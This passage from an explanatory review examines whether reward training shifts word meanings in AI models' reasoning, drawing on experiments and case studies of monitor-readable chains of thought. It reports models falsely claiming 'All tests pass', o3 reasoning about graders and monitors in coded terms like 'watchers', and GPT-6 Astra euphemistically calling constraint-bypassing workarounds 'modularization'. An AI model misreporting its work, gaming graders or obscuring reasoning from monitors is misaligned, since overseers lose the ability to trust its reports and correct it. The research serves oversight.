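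The measure can also be small when a shift in meaning matters a great deal. In an earlier example, the code compiled but failed a test in 60 of 1,000 runs, and a retrained model wrote "All tests pass" anyway. Say that in those runs an engineer would write the phrase with probability 0.01 and the model writes it with probability 0.99, and that the two are otherwise identical. The drift is

0.06 × [0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99)] ≈ 0.27 nats

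An overseer who relied on this measure would worry far more about the model that had become good at multiplication.

### Thirty training runs on school mathematics

Besides giving proofs, Sullivan and Koller experimented on three small base models, which had only been pretrained and had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, five times with rewards for correct answers and five times by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

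They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured legibility. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the first model's answer from the truncated text, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if that answer was wrong. For each kind of training, this produces a curve of how often the guesses matched as the models saw more of the text. The last three rows of the table below give the area between the two curves, and a negative number means the reward-trained models' reasoning was harder to follow.

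| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (first or last answer) | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference when other runs are the readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

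Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were also less accurate, and readers might find confused reasoning harder to predict. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison with versions of similar accuracy, and the reward-trained models' reasoning was still harder to follow.

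Reasoning can become harder to follow without its words changing meaning, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. A few sample texts come closer to showing a change in meaning. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount, and the task is to find the cost of the grooming. The reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another answer, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. A reward-trained Gemma wrote that Lily had 50 + 50 = 100 friends, though the problem gave her 50, and still reached the correct total for Lily and Amy together.

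In all three cases the numbers led to the right answer despite a wrong label or a reversed subtraction, and the reward depended only on the answer. We would expect this if reward training let the meanings of the labels drift. But Sullivan and Koller present the samples as anecdotes. To show that "the cost of the dog" had come to mean the cost of the grooming, we would need to find the model repeatedly using the phrase that way. Otherwise it may just be a mistake by a model that gets three out of four problems wrong.

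The models' answers depended on their chains of thought, however an English reader would interpret the text. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, the original answer became less probable in every run they report. The average drop in probability was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the reward-trained Llama models, but only 0.05 for one of the fine-tuned Gemma models.

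### New tasks and separate dialects

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen differed because it could already do much of the task. Base models tend to keep writing after they answer, often with another question, and the scorer graded only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right 41% of the time before training, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any of the problems and had to learn something new.

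They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. Earlier research suggests that reward training tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If the model can already solve a problem, training only has to make it do so more reliably, in language it already uses. If it can't, training has to reinforce unfamiliar attempts that happen to work, and it can also reinforce any odd wording in them because the reward doesn't penalize it. This would be a problem for oversight, since developers most need reward training on tasks that models can't yet do.

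The hypothesis is plausible, but three models are very little evidence for it. Qwen differs from the other two in size and pretraining as well as initial ability. A better test would be to train one model on a series of tasks, from familiar to new, and see whether its text becomes steadily harder to follow.

In the last row of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training, to show whether the runs drift in the same direction. Reward-trained runs of Llama understood one another less well than fine-tuned runs did, and the same was true of Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run develops its own way of writing. If so, a developer couldn't count on one run of a model to monitor another run's reasoning.

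The result is good evidence against a dialect that all the runs share, since each run would then have read the others' text easily. It is weaker evidence that each run has its own dialect, because badly written text would be hard for every reader, including the other runs. Comparing how well a run predicts answers from its own text and from the other runs' text would help separate the two explanations.

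Sullivan and Koller admit several limits. They used only small models and one set of problems, and the drift they observed was milder than in some frontier models. The models they used as readers have probably drifted from human language themselves. They also ran no experiment on the third theorem, so evidence about the trade-offs of keeping reasoning readable has to come from elsewhere.

### The price of staying in one language

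The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded a base model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

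For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

The company tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, while performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. Sullivan and Koller cite this drop as support for their third theorem. The small drop does fit the theorem, but the theorem would be true even if the drop were too small to measure.

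Mixing languages is also different from changing what words mean. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that put the English word "undefined" into a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The word has its usual mathematical meaning and is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt whether such mixing is real drift, since bilingual people do it too. The language reward, however, can miss a real change in meaning, because it counts words without checking how the model uses them. A chain of thought that called every deleted file "archived" would get full marks for English.

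Restricting a model to one language can lower or raise its accuracy, depending on the task. When Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from using English in its answers to Chinese prompts, its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved its accuracy on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. They also found less language mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account, possibly because they always had the models choose the most probable next token. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found no significant link between how densely a model mixed languages and how accurate it was.

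Reward training can also move a model towards the language it knows best. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on school mathematics in Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose by 17 points to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%, with nearly all the rest in English. Adding a language reward almost completely prevented the switch, though it lowered accuracy modestly. A Qwen model kept reasoning in Korean when it trained on easy problems, but mostly switched to English once the training included harder ones. This fits the idea that difficult tasks cause drift, except that the models went back to a language they already knew instead of inventing a new one, and an English-speaking overseer would find the new text easier to read.

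Rewarding only accuracy doesn't always make a model switch languages. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples to teach a Qwen model to reason in Greek, then trained it with a reward for accuracy alone. Afterward, it still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time. The fine-tuning may have prevented a switch, but this model was also much larger than the one that stopped reasoning in Ukrainian.

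Making solutions easier to read can also reduce accuracy, even within a single language. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check in limited time. They then trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify, while the smaller model learned to catch deliberately misleading ones. People could check the resulting solutions more easily, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

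*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that others can check it. This made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy. The result is consistent with the third theorem because the solver's own language remains unrestricted. But an overseer then reads a translation, and checking that the solution is correct won't reveal whether the translation matches the solver's reasoning.

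### Where "Wait" comes from

In DeepSeek's experiment, reward training also seemed to give a model a new word. R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. In one example, it stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again. DeepSeek-AI presents this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink its work.

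Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 reward-training runs that started from base models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

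The word usually came from training texts. In the model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a later stage of training on text that included written-out reasoning. Of 14 models that did not use the word before learning from examples of reasoning, 13 used it afterward. Imitation can spread habits of wording in this way, as the second theorem allows. So when a word becomes common during reward training, the model may have learned it earlier.

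Reward training has varying effects on words a model learned earlier. One training recipe raised OLMo-3's use of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens, while another, starting from the same model, didn't increase it. In a separate experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin its sentences with "Wait" and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word no longer appeared in a sample of more than 3 million tokens.

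They also tested what "wait" signals by giving OLMo-3 partly finished solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recording whether it wrote the word within the next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reward training | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Both the presence and the absence of "wait" said more about whether an answer was wrong after reward training than before. By the odds formula from the first section, seeing the word multiplied the odds of an error by 47.1 / 19.9 ≈ 2.4 before training and by 73.7 / 25.4 ≈ 2.9 afterwards. Not seeing it multiplied the odds by 0.66 before and 0.35 afterwards.

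So reward training brought the model's use of "wait" closer to what a reader would expect, since the word now follows more of the errors. The model also increasingly left out the comma or repeated the word, and sometimes wrote odd sentences such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1." A monitor that counted every "wait" as a sign of doubt would report more than twice as much doubt after training, even though the word also followed more of the correct steps.

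These tests covered only arithmetic errors, and the reward-training runs used models of up to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics. But the method needs only sampled text, so a developer could measure what "wait" signals in each new version of a model instead of assuming its meaning stays the same.

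## Have words changed meaning in large reasoning models?

Anyone can download an open model and count how often it writes "wait", but the developers of the most capable models keep the raw chains of thought private. Most evidence about vocabulary in those models therefore comes from the developers and the few outside groups that work with them. The most direct evidence concerns o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

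### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The paper studies one stretch of o3's reward training, which aimed to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. It is mainly about "metagaming", its term for reasoning about who or what grades or monitors a task, but it also reports that the model used some unexpected words for these graders and monitors.

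Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how successive versions of the model used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios. Each scenario tells a story. In one, the model has to fix a piece of software that can't be fixed; in another, it plays repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers sorted the uses of each word by whether it referred to something in the story or something outside it, such as a program that grades the run. Early versions rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story. The researchers don't say whether people or another model did the sorting, and some uses must have been hard to classify.

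Words like these are also hard to find. In earlier work, Schoen and others looked for unusual vocabulary by comparing how often each word appears in chains of thought and in ordinary web text. That method easily picks out "overshadow", which was up to 60,000 times as frequent in some of o3's reasoning as on the web. But "watchers" and "scoreboard" make sense in context, and the researchers spotted them only after extensive manual review. Word counts also can't show what a word refers to each time it is used.

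Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the meaning of these terms changed during training. A change of subject could produce much the same figures, though, because the model also wrote more about grading and monitoring as training went on. Suppose that every version writes "watchers" 10 times per 1,000 passages about outside monitoring, and once per 1,000 other passages, where it refers to people in the story. If 10% of passages are about outside monitoring, then 1,000 passages contain

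100 × 0.010 + 900 × 0.001 = 1.9 uses

and 1.0 of these, or 53%, refers to something outside the story. If the proportion of such passages rises to 50%, the total is

500 × 0.010 + 500 × 0.001 = 5.5 uses

and 5.0 of these, or 91%, refer outside. The word is now almost three times as common and refers outside the story much more often, but the model's habits with it haven't changed at all. Counting the uses per passage about monitoring would show whether "watchers" had started to replace more ordinary words such as "graders".

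It may also be too strong to say that these words have a new meaning. A program that monitors a run does watch it, and "scoreboard" is a fairly natural metaphor for whatever records the result. The risk for an overseer is misunderstanding what the words refer to. The prisoner's dilemma has its own score, so a person who reads "the scoreboard" in that scenario would probably think it means the game's. If it refers to a program that grades the whole run, the reader will misunderstand what the model is trying to achieve.

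### "Redwood" and "Myself"

The name "Redwood" is a better candidate for a changed meaning. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, but according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the model seems to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In one scenario, it wrote "Redwood" about once every 2,900 tokens. It even used the name in connection with "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly when recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

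METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, had reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test correctly but wrongly attributed it to groups such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not have been a mistake. The same problem arises with Davidson's friend who called a ketch a yawl. If "Redwood" still names the organisation, the model is wrong about who wrote the test. If the name has become a general word for safety testing, much as "hoover" became a general word for a vacuum cleaner, the model may be correctly saying that it is being tested, without making any claim about who wrote the test.

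The wide range of uses favours reading the word as a general term. But the range isn't conclusive, because a model that wrongly attributed many tests to Redwood Research would write some of the same sentences. The difference matters in practice because someone investigating a strange run would have a reason to contact Redwood Research only if the model meant the organisation.

The model also blurred distinctions that English speakers usually make. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and one chain of thought referred to the same situation as both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that this made it hard to tell even whether the model believed it was in training. An overseer who reads "evaluation" might assume that the model has ruled out training, when the model may not be distinguishing between the two.

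A capitalised "Myself" is more puzzling. Bronson Schoen, the study's first author, has the impression that it often means whatever is writing the chain of thought, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which answers the user. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has examined the reasoning of many models, finds it mostly interchangeable with "I" or "we". A published sample contains both "Myself (analysis channel)", which refers to where the chain of thought is written, and "Myself as ChatGPT". The second phrase is awkward for Schoen's reading because it applies "Myself" to ChatGPT, when the two are supposed to be distinct.

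### Filler

The finished version of o3 is better known for chains of thought that sometimes break into strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which it may repeat many times. Readers would not think they had understood these strings, so the strings are less likely to mislead an overseer than "Redwood", although they may hide whatever the model is doing at that point.

In an informal experiment, nostalgebraist gave o3 a phrase made of filler words it often uses and asked it to think until it had worked out what the phrase meant. It counted the letters of each word, tried synonyms and looked for a hidden code. Partway through, it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word string 14 times, but it never connected that string with the phrase. This suggests that the words don't have a stable meaning that the model can state. Schoen replied that a model might be unable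 to explain a word and still use it in its reasoning, as people do with many of their habits of speech.

Both agree that the long repetitions are probably useless. They disagree more about the same words when they appear on their own. In one sample from the March study, the model writes that someone can "inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" seems to mean something like "a view" or "a record". A monitor that deleted every "vantage" as filler would lose part of that sentence's meaning.

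After OpenAI released several chains of thought from before o3's safety training, Schoen reported that repeated filler was dramatically rarer in them. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, and Schoen concluded, with some surprise, that this fine-tuning was largely responsible for the increase. Reward training may also have contributed, since a scorer that checks only the final answer doesn't penalise filler. The theorem that supervised fine-tuning can cause only a finite amount of drift is compatible with Schoen's conclusion, because a finite amount can still be large.

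The two phenomena also differ in timing. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" had taken on their new uses before safety training began, while most of the repetition came later. So removing the filler would give a developer no reason to assume that the other words had returned to their ordinary uses.

### Words from other languages

Apollo Research measured language mixing in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model. OpenAI included the results in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. In the model's reasoning, 0.55% of tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The newer model's rate was therefore 34 to 46 times as high.

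Apollo found that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, as "undefined" fitted the Chinese sentence about division by zero in the previous section. They also appeared more often when the model's reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops, so this breakdown may explain some of the increase. Counting scripts is only a rough measure of mixing, since it would miss words from other languages that use the Latin script, such as Spanish or Turkish.

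Foreign words can even be evidence that a model is imitating people. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn discusses a chain of thought that contains the Chinese phrase 也不知到. The phrase makes no sense as written, but changing the last character gives 也不知道, "also don't know". Both characters sound like *dào*, and people who type Chinese by sound can easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from text that people typed.

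### The retest of R1

Reasoning can also become hard to read without any particular word standing out. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Within a family of models that shared the same kind of training, larger models tended to reason less legibly, and legibility fell on harder questions.

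For the main test of R1, Jose took 100 graduate-level science questions, removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder, and had the model answer each one three times. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. In another experiment, Jose cut off models' reasoning at a threshold of legibility and had them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts had helped. However, a model may do worse after losing part of its reasoning, whether or not that part was legible. Cutting the same length of legible reasoning would show how much of the drop was due to losing illegible text in particular.

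A larger problem emerged in 2026, when nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose had run R1 through a hosting company called Targon. Using the same code and questions but a different host, Novita, nostalgebraist got considerably different results.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (retest) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
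| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect answers to the questions with the least legible reasoning in Jose's data | 78% | 48% |

Jose had reported that 29.4% of R1's chains of thought scored above 7. In the retest, none scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were only a bit repetitive or convoluted. Both hosts appear to have compressed the model's weights in the same way, so compression doesn't explain the difference. Targon had probably set up the model incorrectly. If so, much of the gibberish came from the software that ran R1, not from R1's training.

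Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still thinks that models got some use out of illegible reasoning, and that the results for QwQ may depend less on the host. Illegible text could help a model more than no text, but less than readable text would. In one analysis, Jose had generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy, although the two were sometimes correlated on individual questions.

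The retest removes one of the main pieces of evidence that reasoning models outside OpenAI write gibberish. It provides little evidence about whether their words have changed meaning, because GPT-4o scored how easily it could follow the text. A chain of thought that used "Redwood" to mean any safety test could have received an excellent score.

### Is drift what happens by default?

Schoen has argued in online discussions that reward training on outcomes shifts the meanings of words unless developers prevent it. Schoen doesn't expect models to invent a new language or to fill their reasoning with "disclaim", and thinks there are probably remedies that take little effort. Schoen compares the shift to what happens with hurried notes on a phone, which gradually turn into a shorthand that no one else can read, even though the writer isn't trying to hide anything.

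Schoen's main evidence is that o3's vocabulary changed before safety training and that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, a problem DeepSeek took steps to correct in its next model. On this view, the readable reasoning of Claude models is not a counterexample, because Anthropic rewarded or penalised the reasoning text itself in earlier models, and later ones learned from reasoning that those models had written. Anthropic also accidentally let the scorer see the reasoning in some training runs for several recent models.

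Nostalgebraist sees o3 as the exception that needs explaining. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models reason in much more ordinary English, even though some of them are more capable than o3 and probably had more reward training. If strange language were the default, some developer who didn't care about legibility should have produced something like o3 by now. Rewarding success at tasks may instead put little pressure on a model's language, either toward or away from ordinary English, so the result depends on the details of the training and on how the model wrote beforehand.

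This led to an objection about method. If an unreadable model supports Schoen's view, and a readable one only shows that its developer must have intervened, then no model could count against it. Schoen's answer is that models with an unknown training history shouldn't count for either side. The odds formula from the first section shows how much turns on that history. Suppose that if drift is not the default, 95% of model families are readable, and that if it is, only those whose developers intervened are. If 80% of developers intervened, finding eight readable families would multiply the odds against Schoen's view by

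(0.95 / 0.80)^8 ≈ 4

If only 30% of them did, the result would be

(0.95 / 0.30)^8 ≈ 10,000

Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that the eight families are independent, which they aren't if developers train their models on text from other developers' models.

We also can't assume that intervening makes reasoning more readable. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on chains of thought during safety training, and the filler increased. Schoen replies that this is a different kind of pressure from rewarding reasoning that sounds helpful and harmless. That seems fair, but it means we can't explain a readable model by saying the developer must have intervened unless we know what the intervention was.

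A more basic weakness of the argument from readable models is that readability is poor evidence about meaning. "Scoreboard" was readable too, and researchers with access to successive versions of the model needed a long manual review to notice that its meaning had changed. The readable reasoning of other model families is therefore strong evidence that filler isn't the default, but only weak evidence that familiar words keep their reference. But nobody has shown such a change in those families, and a few words in one training run can't establish what usually happens.

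### Inherited style

The other main argument against default drift comes from 1a3orn, who thinks a model's style of reasoning depends mostly on the text it learned from shortly before reward training. To test whether models are inventing a compressed language, 1a3orn read the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, whose training had penalised long chains of thought, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the model worked through a puzzle, it dropped verbs and then spaces, and began to abbreviate "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

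These abbreviations are inefficient for the model, though they look like the start of an efficient private code. A model's computation depends on the number of tokens, not letters. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, as with "Fish" and "Fs". One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full names. People save effort by leaving out letters, so the model was apparently copying the way people write notes, even where this made its own text longer.

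That is good evidence about where the abbreviations came from, but not evidence against the kind of change found in o3, because "Dg" still stands for the event called Dog. A model could inherit its style from people and still start using an inherited word for something new. 1a3orn argues that calling a grader "watchers" is at most new jargon, and that bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a new language in five minutes. Schoen agrees that it isn't a new language, but unexplained jargon can still mislead a reader.

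Inheritance may also reduce the number of independent cases. Excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of o3's filler. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained these models partly on o3's reasoning, in which case the drift happened once, in o3, and the later models copied it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it is right, a word whose use changed in one model could pass to its successors through imitation and already be present before their reward training began.

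1a3orn had also suspected that researchers were showing only the strangest chain of thought in a thousand, but withdrew this after seeing how common the odd words were. Outsiders can still read only a small selection of full chains of thought. A much better test of the default would be to train several copies of one model in the same way, some with pressure on the reasoning text and some without, and compare what particular words refer to. The small open runs in the previous section come closest to this, and their results were mixed.

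### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The main change is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so a reader has less text to interpret, whatever the words mean.

On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal "code modularization", while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "mildly euphemistic" and doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment. Modularization means dividing a program into separate parts, which a workaround can involve, so Astra's description may be true in the ordinary sense but omit that the workaround bypassed a constraint. The word would have changed meaning if Astra regularly used it for workarounds that didn't divide anything up, and a few examples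 of each kind of workaround would be enough to check.

The card also includes short samples from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to illustrate a different point. Their grammar is clipped ("We need answer multiple choice"), but they contain none of the filler that made o3 notorious. There are too few samples to show that the filler has disappeared, and they are even weaker evidence about changes as subtle as those in "watchers" or "Redwood".

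### Words among AI agents

A word's use can also change outside training. On MoltBook, a social network where all the participants are AI agents, some agents founded a religion, and more than 521 took up the word "crustafarian" for its followers. Lin, Chang and colleagues asked in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (October 2026) whether words on MoltBook settle into stable meanings as they do among people.

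For each week, they trained a small program to give every word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The drift of a word from one week to the next is

d(t) = 1 − cos(v(t), v(t+1))

where v(t) is its vector in week t and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Lin and colleagues also checked how far each word kept the same 25 nearest neighbours. They then measured whether a word that drifted a lot in one period tended to drift a lot in the next, which they take as a sign that a community's past usage constrains its later usage. They compared eight weeks of MoltBook with Reddit and with PTT, a Taiwanese forum whose posts they grouped by month.

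| | PTT | Reddit | MoltBook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.226 |
| Overlap between successive sets of neighbours | 0.332 | 0.384 | 0.268 |
| Correlation between successive amounts of drift | 0.622 | 0.313 | 0.167 |

Drift on MoltBook was about twice as high as on the human forums. The overlap figures mean that a typical word kept roughly 11 of its 25 neighbours from one week to the next on MoltBook, and 14 on Reddit. Lin and colleagues tested the correlations by shuffling the order of the weeks. The correlation for MoltBook was no higher than expected by chance (p = 0.41), while the correlations for the human forums were clearly higher.

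For example, the neighbours of "moltspay" were at first other words for payment systems, such as "agentpay" and "agentwallet". Later they were the names of unrelated programming tools, although agents wrote "moltspay" as often as before. The neighbours of "crustafarian" changed from terms specific to the new religion to more general religious words, such as "scripture" and "taoism".

These changes can happen without any agent using a word in a new sense. A word's neighbours also change when people or agents discuss the same thing in a different context. For example, the name of a payment service will appear near the names of programming tools if agents begin writing about how to install it. MoltBook also showed unusually high drift after the researchers shuffled text between weeks, so part of the gap reflects how varied its posts are at any one time.

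MoltBook's age is another difficulty, since these eight weeks were its entire history. Lin and colleagues therefore looked at the first eight weeks of a new human forum on Reddit about programming with AI. Its correlation was only 0.082, lower than MoltBook's, but it depended on the order of the weeks. They see this as a sign that newness alone doesn't explain MoltBook's result. With only seven week-to-week changes for each word, though, the estimates are very rough, so it is hard to conclude much from the Reddit correlation being statistically significant when MoltBook's higher one wasn't.

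Lin and colleagues suggest that words on MoltBook don't settle because the agents' weights are frozen. An agent can read earlier posts in a conversation, but reading them doesn't change the model, so each new conversation starts from the same habits. Training changed o3's weights, and o3 kept using "watchers" in the new way from one task to the next. Starting a new conversation would remove a convention that exists only in the posts an agent has just read, but not one that training has built into the model.

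## How can an overseer test what a word means to a model?

When training builds a new use of a word into a model's weights, no earlier conversation explains that use, so an overseer has to find it by experiment. The simplest experiment is to add the word to an instruction and see how the output changes.

### What a phrase does to the output

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, call this change the phrase's operational semantics. Someone who asks for an "enthusiastic" article probably expects more energy and the same facts. To find phrases that do something else, they used a method that works like this:

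1. Have the model write an article from a plain prompt with a phrase added, such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats".
2. Calculate how the model's internal numbers for the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", would have to change to make that same article more probable. Average the result over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for other phrases, and look for pairs that push the model in nearly the same direction, or in very different ones.
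4. Ask people whether they would expect the two phrases in each pair to go together.
5. Where people and the model disagree, generate new texts and have a judge compare them.

The second step gives each phrase w a vector:

e(w) = average over prompts of ∇ log p(article written with w | plain prompt)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. Comparing gradients reduced the number of pairs that people had to label from a possible 27,084 to 1,260.

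Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote "enthusiastic" texts that were more "dishonest" than its plain ones 97% of the time. When it edited its answers to ethical questions to make them "humorous", they became more "demeaning" 100% of the time. When Mistral 7B, another small model, edited its answers to be "witty", they became more "harassing" 78% of the time.

Each percentage is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the text written with the phrase to be the more dishonest of the two, so a slight exaggeration counted as much as an invented fact. If a phrase had no effect, GPT-4 would still pick the text written with it up to half the time. The 97% is far above that, so the effect is real, but the figure doesn't show how large it is. In one example, the plain article about a space telescope mentions its latest findings and launch date. The enthusiastic one promises to blow the reader's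 mind and presents water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life.

Jones and colleagues measure only whether a model does what its users expect, not why, so their work doesn't settle whether "enthusiastic" means something different to Llama. A side effect seems the better explanation. People who write quickly make more spelling mistakes, but "quickly" doesn't mean "with spelling mistakes". Likewise, a lot of enthusiastic human writing exaggerates, and a model could pick up the exaggeration along with the style while using the word just as we do.

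Two more tests would help to decide whether "enthusiastic" partly means "dishonest" to the model. An overseer could ask for an article that is "enthusiastic and strictly accurate". If the exaggeration disappears and the energy remains, the model can separate the two. The overseer could also have the model sort existing texts by whether they are enthusiastic. If the word does partly mean "dishonest", the model should be less likely to apply it to a lively, accurate article, and might apply it to a calm, false one.

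A principle's side effects matter even if its words have kept their meaning. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model edits its answers to fit written principles and then trains on the edited versions, so it can learn a principle's side effects too. When Mistral edited its answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from Anthropic's 2023 list of principles, the edited answers were more "manipulative" than the originals 85% of the time.

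### "A lack answer"

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a model a new word whose effect they had chosen, then asked the model what the word meant. They added one token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that token's vector until "Give me a ___ answer" produced one-sentence answers. The training examples contained no definition of the word.

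Researchers trained Gemma on a new word and then asked it for ten synonyms. The list included "lack", which looked like a mistake, so they tested it by putting "lack" in the prompt in place of the new word. Gemma's answers then averaged 15.8 sentences, compared with 42.9 when the prompt had no extra request. When asked for "a lack answer" about tiramisu, it named three ingredients and added "Repeat." "Lack" also cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

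Hewitt and colleagues call this check plug-in evaluation: replace the word with the model's own account of it, and measure how much of the effect survives. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" achieved

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65%

of the intended shortening. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to people but causes similar behaviour in models.

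It is less certain that this meaning of "lack" is unique to machines. "A lack answer" isn't English, and a person asked for one might also guess that something should be missing. Hewitt and colleagues call the experiment informal, and their comparison was with prompts that made no extra request. Some of the shortening could come from the oddness of the request, although "record", which Gemma offered in a later test, had no effect. Giving people the same instruction would show whether they read it differently.

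That later test used seven new words trained to have different effects. The table shows how much of the intended change each prompt produced for four of the words, and the average for all seven. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| Intended effect | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
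| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

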